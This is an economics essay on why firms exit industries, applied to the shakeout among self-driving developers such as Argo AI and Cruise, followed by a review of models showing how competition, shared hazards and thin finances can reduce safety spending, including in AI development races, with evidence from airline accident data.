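Sutton's theory predicts a limit on how many firms can remain, but not which ones will leave. In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994) attribute a firm's exit to its failure to adopt a new technology. In their model, an invention raises the most efficient size of a firm. Firms that manage to use the invention expand, and the rest leave the industry. They fitted the model to American tire makers, many of which went out of business in the 1920s. The Banbury mixer, a machine invented in 1916, seemed to explain the timing of these exits, while car sales did not.

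If the model is right, a shakeout should follow a particular invention. *The Life Cycle of U.S. Tire Industry* argues that the model's sequence of one innovation followed by one refinement is too simple to describe the history of tires or many other industries.

*Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) argues that large firms gain more from each improvement because they can use it on more of what they sell. Suppose a software fix costs $10 million and saves $1,000 per car each year. A firm with 10,000 cars recovers the cost in one year, while a firm with 1,000 cars takes ten. The larger firm therefore makes more improvements, which help it grow, and its growth makes further improvements more profitable. Small firms and late entrants fall behind and leave over many years, even if no single invention triggers their exit and they never make a serious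 mistake.

The history of American carmaking fits this pattern fairly well. Klepper's *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* describes more than 200 firms in the first fifteen years, then a long shakeout that left three dominant ones, even though the market grew strongly throughout.

How suddenly firms leave a market may depend on how large an advantage successful firms gain. In the model in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025), small firms randomly make innovations that cut their running costs and turn them into large firms. If large and small firms have the same costs, there is no shakeout. If the gap is wide, small firms stay only for the chance of becoming large, and all the small firms leave as soon as the market has as many large firms as it can support. In the paper's numerical example, a twofold difference in running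 costs is enough to cause this mass exit. With smaller differences, small firms leave gradually, partly because each hopes that another will go first.

### Outlasting a better rival

Economists call this kind of waiting a war of attrition. Suppose two identical firms each spend $2 billion a year in a market with room for one, and the survivor will get $20 billion. A firm should leave at once if its rival is certain to stay, but wait if its rival is certain to leave tomorrow. The two are in balance when each has a 10% chance of quitting in any year, because waiting a year then gives the other firm a 10% chance of $20 billion, which is worth the $2 billion it spends. The contest lasts five years on average and costs the two firms $20 billion together, as much as the prize.

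Such fights do seem to happen. Takahashi (2011), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, studied American cinemas from 1949 to 1955, when television was taking their audiences. He estimated that cinemas losing money stayed open if their owners expected to outlast the competition.

A war of attrition can still end with the more efficient firm in place. *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models two firms that each know their own costs but not the other's. The longer a firm stays, the more likely it is that its costs are low, so a high-cost firm gradually grows less confident that its rival will leave. If the two look alike from outside, the one with higher costs exits first.

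With more firms, many of the exits can happen immediately. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1999) analyzes the case where firms outnumber places and a firm's costs end when it quits. If ten firms want three places, the six that value a place least quit at once, and the other four compete until one more quits.

In these models, a firm stays as long as staying is worth the money, but a real firm can run out of money first. Suppose firm A is four years from success and has $6 billion, while firm B is six years away and has $20 billion. Both spend $2 billion a year. A is the better firm, but it will run out of money and close after three years, one year before it would have succeeded. If B's managers know how much money A has left, they have even more reason to wait for it to close.

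A could survive by raising another $2 billion, and investors should want to lend it the money if they know A is only four years away. But they may have no way to know, because a short test record reveals little about rare failures, and A and B could look equally good on the road. B doesn't have to convince outsiders, though its directors may still decide that the money would earn more elsewhere. General Motors, for example, stopped funding Cruise even though it could have afforded to continue.

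The explanations differ mainly in who should go and when:

| Explanation | Who leaves | When |
|---|---|---|
| Jovanovic's waiting firms | Firms with no sales yet | When the chance of success and the price are both falling |
| Sutton | Firms that cannot match rivals' spending on quality | As the market grows |
| Jovanovic and MacDonald | Firms that fail to adopt a major invention | In a wave after the invention |
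| Klepper | Small firms and late entrants | Gradually, as the leaders grow |
| War of attrition | Firms with high costs or a short runway | The weakest at once, the others after a costly wait |

### What could keep more firms in the market

Knowledge leaks weaken Klepper's mechanism, because a large firm gains less from an improvement that its rivals can quickly copy, but they may not let more firms survive. In a version of Beraja and Buera's model, innovation gets easier after other firms have innovated. When success brought a large enough cost advantage, all the remaining small firms still exited as soon as the market was full. In that case, leaks help followers become large sooner, but the market supports only a limited number of large firms.

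Cheaper methods for late entrants have a larger effect because they lower F, the entry cost. In the first example, cutting F from $10 billion to $1 billion raises the number of firms the market can hold from three to ten. Cheaper methods can also shorten the wait. A newcomer that needs only two years at $2 billion a year would pay $3.6 billion for a prize worth $16.4 billion, though the prize shrinks if many others also enter. But the newcomer still has to show that its cars are safe, and better software does not reduce the 275 million miles in RAND's simplest test.

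If a supplier sells its technology to everyone, robotaxi companies can pay a fee per car instead of the sunk cost of developing it themselves. More companies can then run robotaxis, but the supplier still has to recover its own development costs, which limits how many suppliers there can be. Shared technology can also favor large firms. Tire companies could install a Banbury mixer without having invented one, but if Jovanovic and MacDonald are right, the machine still caused a shakeout because it was most profitable in large plants.

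## Who left self-driving and who remains

Six well-known self-driving developers changed hands or lost their funding between 2020 and 2024.

| Date | Developer | What happened | Money | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Zoox, a start-up | Amazon bought it, and it is still operating | Reportedly more than $1.2 billion | Zoox was looking for funds |
| December 2020 | Uber's self-driving unit | Aurora, a rival developer, took it over | Uber also put $400 million into Aurora | Uber wanted to concentrate on rides and deliveries |
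| April 2021 | Lyft's self-driving unit | Toyota bought it | $550 million | Lyft wanted to cut about $100 million a year in costs |
| October 2022 | Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen closed it | Ford wrote off $2.7 billion | Profits were too far away |
| February 2024 | Apple's car project | Apple cancelled it | Reportedly more than $10 billion over a decade | Apple gave none in public |
| December 2024 | Cruise | General Motors (GM) stopped funding its robotaxis | More than $10 billion | Growing the service would take too much time and money |

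Uber's deal was a sale in name only. Uber handed over its unit along with $400 million, and got Aurora shares in return.

Some of what these companies had paid for survived. Aurora, Toyota and Amazon took over working teams, and many engineers at Argo AI and Cruise moved to their parent companies' driver assistance projects. But the parent companies had paid to develop robotaxis, and a finished robotaxi would have been worth much more to them than a team of engineers.

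### Why Ford closed Argo AI

Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI in 2017 and, according to Just Auto, expected to bring Level 4 technology broadly to market by 2021. Volkswagen joined in 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, valued at $1.6 billion. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) reports that Argo AI was considering a stock-market listing only 18 months before it closed. In July 2022 it still had more than 2,000 workers.

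When Ford announced the closure, its chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that by one estimate more than $100 billion had gone into Level 4 driving, yet "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale" (MarketBeat, *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*). Farley didn't say who made the estimate or what it counted, so it is only a rough guide to the industry's spending.

Ford's finance chief, John Lawler, told the same investors that a meaningful business was more than five years away. Five years earlier, Ford had expected a broad launch in four years. A firm can be right to keep going if its estimate of the time remaining stays the same, but Ford's estimate had grown.

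Ford had $32 billion in cash and could have afforded to wait. Lawler said the company was "not capital constrained", but he wanted to spend the money on driver assistance, which would reach more customers and earn a return sooner. Doug Field, who ran Ford's technology development, said talent was scarcer than capital, and he wanted Argo AI's engineers to work on driver assistance too.

Money was a problem as well as the delay. Even with working software, Ford would have had to pay for depots, detailed maps and a large fleet, plus cars with human drivers for weather the software couldn't handle. Argo AI had also relied on raising money from the stock market, which had become much harder, and it failed to find other investors. Farley called access to funding one of perhaps ten factors in the decision.

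Farley also thought Ford "won't necessarily have to create that technology" itself. If another company solved the problem and sold the result, Ford could skip the most expensive years of development and still have driverless cars.

### Why GM stopped funding Cruise

GM owned about 90% of Cruise and was spending roughly $2 billion a year on it. GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, said the company had spent a year reviewing its strategy and talked to potential investors, but that none of the options served its shareholders. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* quotes him as saying that a robotaxi business would need a lot more time and capital "beyond the $10 billion we have already invested". GM (2024) also cited an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market".

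At a discount rate of 10%, funding Cruise for another five years at $2 billion a year would have cost GM the equivalent of $7.9 billion at the start. GM would have broken even if Cruise had been worth about $13 billion at the end. Fourteen months after GM's decision, investors valued Waymo at $126 billion, so a business a tenth as valuable would almost have covered the cost.

GM had reasons to quit, even if it looks impatient in hindsight. Jacobson expected launching the service to cost extra, and Cruise might have failed even with that spending. If the chance of success was one in three, a successful Cruise would have had to be worth $39 billion for GM to break even, before counting any extra spending.

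GM also had a product to move the engineers to. Super Cruise, its driver assistance system, was already available on more than 20 models and covered over 10 million miles a month, about twice the distance Cruise's cars had driven without a driver in the company's entire history.

### The companies still operating in late 2026

Waymo has about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities. It aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report described in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), but it suspended its freeway rides a few weeks later.

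This growth depends on money from investors and lenders. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion funding round in February. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) cited a report that Alphabet would provide $13 billion of it, which would leave about $3 billion from other investors. In October, Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first debt financing.

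Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo. It includes the company in a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division contains other businesses, so the loss is not all Waymo's. Alphabet as a whole made an operating profit of $40.6 billion that quarter, about 20 times the division's loss, and few other companies could absorb a loss of that size so easily.

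Tesla is much smaller but growing fast. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by July, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026), and a million by early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). By late October they had driven 558,000 in a single week. Its fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that the company did not make clear whether this included miles with a supervisor on board.

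Zoox, which builds its own vehicle with no steering wheel, began offering the public free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, then expanded to San Francisco. Aurora prioritized trucks after taking over Uber's self-driving unit, and in 2025 it began hauling freight in Texas without a driver. It soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

In China, Pony.ai and WeRide together have more than 5,000 robotaxis, more than Waymo has, and Baidu's Apollo Go is a third large operator. None of the three is likely to compete with Waymo in the United States, because a US rule adopted in January 2025 bars self-driving software with links to China, starting with 2027 model-year cars.

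### How concentrated is the American market?

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Driverless miles are the best available basis for a rough estimate of market concentration. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.90 million a week from April to June, against 558,000 in Tesla's best week. If these were the only two firms, Waymo would have 87.5% of the miles and Tesla 12.5%, for a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 7,800.

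This figure is approximate. It leaves out Zoox and other small operators, although the index would still be about 7,100 if another firm had 5% of the miles. The two companies' figures also come from different dates, and both companies have probably grown since. Waymo's California mileage, for example, rose by 18% between the second and third quarters, according to Hubbard.

Miles are also a poor substitute for sales. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, and its rides there fell by 3% in the third quarter even as its mileage rose. An index based on rides or revenue could therefore be quite different, but the companies don't publish comparable figures.

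A national figure also doesn't show what passengers in each city can choose from. In Austin, Tesla drove 438,000 miles in one October week, while Waymo had averaged 406,000 a week in the spring. Their shares are almost equal, so the index is about 5,000, the lowest possible with two firms. Passengers can also take a taxi with a human driver or use their own car, so even a company with nearly all the robotaxis can't charge whatever it likes.

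The national concentration index has probably fallen in the last few years. After Cruise took its cars off the road in late 2023, Waymo provided nearly all the paid driverless rides in the country, so the index must have been close to 10,000. Tesla's arrival brought it down, even though Apple and GM gave up in the meantime. Waymo's large share is therefore due partly to its early start and partly to its rivals' departures.

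### Was the cost of reliability to blame?

The causes differed across the six cases. Uber and Lyft were losing money and wanted to cut costs, and the pandemic had badly hurt their ride-hailing businesses. Ford and GM had the money but no longer thought robotaxis were the best use of it.

Naughton and Raymunt report that Ford's decision to leave Argo AI led Volkswagen to leave too, and that the two companies kept cooperating on electric and commercial vehicles. A quarrel between them therefore probably didn't end Argo AI. Shared ownership may still have made it more fragile, because either partner could leave the other to cover all the costs. Both chief executives who agreed the deal had left by the time Argo AI closed, so their successors had less reason to defend it.

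The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero to more than 3% between March and October 2022, and shares in self-driving companies fell heavily. Aurora's shares had lost about 80% of their value that year by the time Argo AI closed. This helps explain why Argo AI couldn't find investors, but it doesn't explain the Zoox, Uber and Lyft deals, which were all made while rates were close to zero.

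Higher rates also reduce a business's value more when its profits are further away. If investors' required return rises from 10% to 13%, a payment due in five years loses 14% of its present value, while one due in ten years loses 26%. A robotaxi business close to making money would have coped much better with the events of 2022.

Uber and Cruise had each suspended testing or service after a serious crash, and those crashes may have contributed to their parent companies' decisions to leave self-driving. Argo AI, Lyft, Apple and Zoox had no comparable accident.

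Ford and GM both said they were turning to driver assistance, which is the best alternative to the cost of reliability as an explanation for why they left self-driving. But the two explanations overlap. Driver assistance was attractive because a company could sell it years before its software was reliable enough to drive alone. If the last few nines of reliability had been cheap, Ford would have had less reason to choose between driver assistance and self-driving.

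The depots, maps and vehicles that Ford listed are harder to attribute to reliability. Waymo is already reliable enough to carry passengers without a driver, yet the division it belongs to still loses about $2 billion a quarter, and Waymo says its new funding is for expansion. A developer that reaches high reliability therefore still has to spend heavily on cars and staff.

That bill is easier to finance, however, because outsiders can look at Waymo's record. Waymo borrowed $5 billion after showing that its service worked in many cities. GM found no new investors on terms it liked, and Argo AI found none at all, since outsiders had to guess how far it was from a working service.

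The delay in reaching high reliability was probably the main reason Argo AI shut down, and an important factor at Cruise. Company statements are weak evidence for this, because executives would rather announce a change of strategy than admit that their engineers had fallen behind. Ford's missed launch date is stronger evidence, because the company had published the date years before it had any failure to explain.

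### Did the richest parents win?

If survival were mainly a matter of money, developers with rich owners should have outlasted the rest. Among the best-known firms, they didn't:

| | Still developing | Gave up or sold |
|---|---|---|
| Large profits from another business | Waymo, Zoox (under Amazon), Apollo Go, Tesla | Argo AI, Apple's car project, Cruise |
| No such profits | Pony.ai, WeRide, Aurora | Uber's unit, Lyft's unit |

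Four of the seven developers with a rich owner or business behind them are still working on self-driving, as are three of the five without such backing. Apple is the clearest example of a rich developer leaving, since it was one of the richest companies in the world when it gave up.

However, the table is biased towards firms that became famous. It omits many small start-ups that ran out of money, such as the trucking company Starsky Robotics, and a full list would probably make wealth look more important to survival. Zoox might well have failed if Amazon had not bought it. Pony.ai and WeRide also had help from investors, including Toyota and the Renault-Nissan alliance.

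Money can keep a developer operating, but its owner also has to want to continue. In Jovanovic's model, firms leave when their people are more useful elsewhere, which fits this part of the record well. Ford, Volkswagen and GM all sell cars and could move self-driving engineers to driver assistance. Alphabet, Amazon and Baidu are not carmakers, so this alternative was worth less to them. Apple wasn't a carmaker either, but it reportedly moved many of the project's staff to generative AI.

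Tesla sells cars and driver assistance and is still developing robotaxis. It uses similar software for driver assistance and robotaxis, so its driver assistance customers help pay for the robotaxis. Ford and GM would have had to fund the two separately.

This explanation relies on hindsight, and a dozen companies are too few to test it properly. But it accounts for the choices of Ford and GM, which a shortage of money doesn't.

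In Jovanovic's main model, all the waiting firms give up on the same day, but the self-driving exits were spread over more than four years. Klepper's account allows for gradual exits but attributes them to the growth of larger rivals. Waymo was still tiny when Uber, Lyft and Ford decided to leave, and their problem was the wait itself. By the time GM left, Waymo was growing quickly, and GM mentioned competition.

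Sutton's theory of rising sunk costs also fits the later years better than the earlier ones. Waymo raised more in February 2026 than GM spent on Cruise in eight years, so a company that wants to match it needs far more money than before. But Sutton's theory is about money that a firm spends on quality and can't recover, and much of Waymo's money will go on cars, some of which it could resell.

### Could the market open up again?

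Tesla's growth is the best evidence that Waymo's lead may not last. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million. Tesla says it reached 10 million miles about a year and a half after its first robotaxi rides in June 2025. Even if many of those miles were supervised, a later entrant can evidently build up a service much faster than Waymo did.

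Tesla relies on end-to-end learning. Supporters of this approach expect it to make entry cheaper, because a developer can train the system on more driving data instead of writing rules and making detailed maps for each new city. But Tesla had spent about a decade on driver assistance before its first robotaxi ride and could collect data from millions of customers' cars, so its own entry was not cheap.

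Wayve, a British start-up founded in 2017, is a better test of whether end-to-end learning lowers the cost of entry. It has no fleet of customers' cars and plans to sell its software to carmakers and ride-hailing companies. It raised more than $1 billion in a single round in 2024, so even this approach is expensive, though the sum is much less than GM spent on Cruise.

The chipmaker Nvidia also sells computers and software for driverless cars. In October 2025 it announced a plan with Uber to build up a fleet of 100,000 vehicles, starting in 2027. The industry has missed launch dates before, so the fleet may not arrive as planned.

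Companies that stopped developing their own systems can return to the market through suppliers like these. Uber already offers rides in Waymo's cars in some cities, and Lyft works with Waymo in Nashville. By June 2026, InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026) was covering Uber, Wayve and the carmaker Lucid alongside Waymo and Tesla. Volkswagen never left altogether. In the month it abandoned Argo AI, it announced a €2.4 billion deal to invest in China's Horizon Robotics, and it kept its plan for a driverless service in Hamburg with another partner.

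More companies could offer rides without more companies developing the software. If ten robotaxi brands bought their driving systems from two suppliers, passengers would have ten choices, but one software fault could affect half the market. An index based on the brands would not reflect this risk.

Newcomers also have much less evidence that their cars are safe. At the pace of its best October week, Tesla would need more than nine years to drive the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had completed by June. This lack of evidence holds a company back more in some places than in others. Kothari points out that Texas and Florida, where most of Tesla's robotaxis are, place fewer restrictions on driverless cars than other states do. A company can enter those markets long before it has a record like Waymo's.

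## Why competition can reduce spending on safety

A company that starts a service before it has much evidence of safety has to decide how much to spend on dangers it hasn't found yet. Competition can reduce that spending in three ways, each of which can happen without the others. The first firm to arrive may win a prize that later ones miss. Rivals and the public may bear part of the harm that a firm causes. And a firm that is almost out of money has little to lose if something goes wrong.

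### The prize for arriving first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

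Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With n equally cautious teams, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by se, so the team gains εse/μ. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

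The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

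A larger μ makes the race safer, because capability then decides most of it and skimping on safety gains a team little.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by being reckless. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams are reckless, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

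Information raises the danger because some teams learn from it that they need to take risks. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader drops more precautions the closer the second team is. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer together, which is why the risk at μ = 10 rises from 10% to 22%.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If enmity (e) were 0.5 instead of 1, the 60% in the table would fall to 20%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives two reasons why firms might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: arriving first may not be much of an advantage, and a disaster could damage the wider economy they depend on.

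The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race over several rounds. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately, but added to their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

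The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The evidence that players took risks after their opponent had done so was much stronger (p = 0.002 or less). The experiment is therefore better evidence that players take risks in response to a rival's risk-taking than that they do so because they are behind.

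### Sharing the danger

A shared hazard can also make firms move too fast, because each firm gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled a shared hazard and a prize together to see how much each contributes to the excess speed.

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of three laboratories destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each laboratory keeps its business, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a given rival by 2.5.

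The three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same pace for all three to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. Going slower lowers the risk because safety research has more time to accumulate before the most dangerous systems arrive.

A racing laboratory weighs the reduction in risk from waiting a month against what it would gain by arriving a month sooner. In Gan's baseline, that gain is worth 2.75% of its expected payoff, with 0.25% coming from getting its money earlier and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. If only one of the three laboratories waits a month, the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) falls by a third as much as if all three wait. A laboratory will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by at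 least 8.25 percentage points. A common rule that delays all three is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 points, because they slow down together and one of them still wins the prize.

Gan calls the prize race the contest, and the harm to others that a laboratory ignores the hazard externality. Removing them one at a time gives four cases:

| Contest for the prize? | Hazard externality? | Cut in hazard that justifies a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
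|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8.25 points | 50% | 75% |
| Yes | No | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
| No | Yes | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
| No | No (common rule) | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A laboratory that ignores the danger to its two rivals gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

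The calibration is illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore assumes the 18 months and produces the 69 months as a result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed pace. The model also leaves out what laboratories earn from customers while they race, a large omission for companies that already sell their products.

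The common rule in this model is extreme, since it nearly stops capability research, so that most of the progress comes from growth in computing power. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If only one laboratory adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that full and immediate publication of research would work as well as a common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each laboratory's research would speed up all the others. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some of their work private.

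### Can danger stop a race?

Economists who have modeled this find that firms won't necessarily slow down by themselves, even when there is a large risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda said in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms would still race "because other firms are racing". A firm that dropped out would lose its chance of the prize and still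 suffer any catastrophe.

In Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a firm that waits gets almost nothing if its rival succeeds, and suffers the same ruin as everyone else if its rival fails. Because the firm risks the same ruin whether it waits or acts, the threat of ruin cancels out of its decision and doesn't deter it, however severe the catastrophe. A worse catastrophe only increases the number of situations in which firms rush into a bet they expect to lose.

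Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that the risk of a disaster can stop two firms from racing. In their model, each firm chooses a speed and can change it at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits.

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a firm racing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 20% a year and reduces its rival's by 10%. Safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profit grows 5 percentage points a year faster. If one firm races by itself, its profit grows 10 points faster. With a constant risk of disaster whenever the leader is ahead of safety, there are three possible outcomes:

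- Below 5% a year, the extra growth is worth the risk even when both firms race, so they race.
- Between 5% and 10%, both would do better by holding back, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Above 10%, two firms racing flat out is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

If safety has fallen too far behind, the leading developer stops waiting for it to catch up and keeps racing, even when the risk is high.

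Tan differs from Fudenberg and Koh on whether holding back reduces the risk. The firm Tan describes expects its rival to go ahead regardless, so waiting protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, and its rival may slow down too after catching up. Tan's account fits a firm that believes its rivals will never stop, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits one that trusts its rivals to respond.

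Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone notices. Teams that choose their safety level only once can use news about rivals only to decide how much risk to take, while firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to check that the other is still showing restraint.

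These models of shared ruin fit self-driving only loosely. A robotaxi crash can damage rivals' reputations and bring stricter rules, but it doesn't wipe out every robotaxi company.

### Firms with little to lose

A firm may neglect safety even with no rivals and no prize for speed. The owners of a limited company can usually lose no more than they put in, so they ignore any harm beyond that.

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and $30 million of safety work would make it one percentage point less likely. The work is worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, to society. But it is worth only $10 million to a firm with $1 billion to lose, so the firm doesn't do it. The work would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $3 billion to lose.

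The firm would also need to expect to be in business when any penalty is due. A firm with $5 billion at stake values the same work at $50 million. If it has an even chance of closing before then, the value drops to $25 million and the firm again skips the work.

Penalties for cutting corners on safety often come late. Koopman, in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, points out that a recall or other consequence may not come until after a company's next funding round. By then the company may have the money it needed, or may no longer exist. He also thinks a company will inevitably put its survival above its safety goals.

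Safety work can cost a start-up's owners far more than the amount spent if the company has little money to spare. Suppose a start-up has $300 million, spends $25 million a month, and needs 11 more months to reach the result that will persuade investors to fund it again. Those months will cost $275 million, so if it also spends $30 million on safety, it will run out of money just before it reaches that result. The owners would then lose the whole company, so they might refuse to fund the safety work even if they would have to pay for every accident in full.

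Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest. If the firm in the first example had to insure against the full $10 billion, and the insurer could measure its risk accurately, the safety work would save it about $100 million in premiums. But the risk of rare accidents would be hard to measure from a short record.

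### Does a shakeout make firms more careful?

Firms that survive a shakeout should have more reason to invest in safety because each has more to lose. Suppose a market goes from ten firms, each with $1 billion to lose, to two, each with $5 billion to lose. None of the ten would have paid $30 million for safety work, but both survivors would, because the work is worth $50 million to each of them.

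Survivors also face fewer rivals. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 81% with four laboratories, 75% with three and 53% with two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation raises risk. In their model, when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the outcome safer, because the extra money pays for safety as well as speed.

A shakeout that ends with two rich firms first leaves eight running out of money. Each month, these firms have less to lose and are less likely to survive long enough to pay for an accident. Safety could therefore get worse while firms are failing and improve only after most of them have gone.

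How firms behave during the shakeout also depends on how many are expected to survive it, because fewer survivors means a bigger prize for each. In Gan's model, raising the prize from half to three-quarters of the industry's value raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, while cutting it to a quarter lowers the chance to 49%. A market expected to end up with one or two winners could therefore be more dangerous during the shakeout and safer afterward.

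### Evidence from airlines

Airlines are a useful test because the United States has detailed records of their finances and accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) used data from 1957 to 1986 on 35 large American passenger airlines and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small or medium-sized.

Rose compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin the year before, so the cost of an accident could not explain a low margin. She also allowed for each airline's experience, the number and length of its flights, and the harsher conditions in Alaska. Fatal accidents were too rare to study separately, at about one per airline every six years, so she counted all accidents that caused deaths, serious injuries or substantial damage. She found a similar pattern in less serious incidents between 1981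 and 1986.

There are several possible reasons. An airline short of cash may not be able to afford newer aircraft, more training or more frequent maintenance. One close to bankruptcy may not expect to bear the full cost of a crash. And a good reputation is worth less to an airline with poor prospects. Rose's results fit all of these explanations but don't show which is right. Bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents, in which case extra money alone would not make an airline safer.

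Earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' profits and their safety, but their samples were small for events as rare as accidents. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more data from after the industry's deregulation in 1978 and again found that accidents rose as profits fell.

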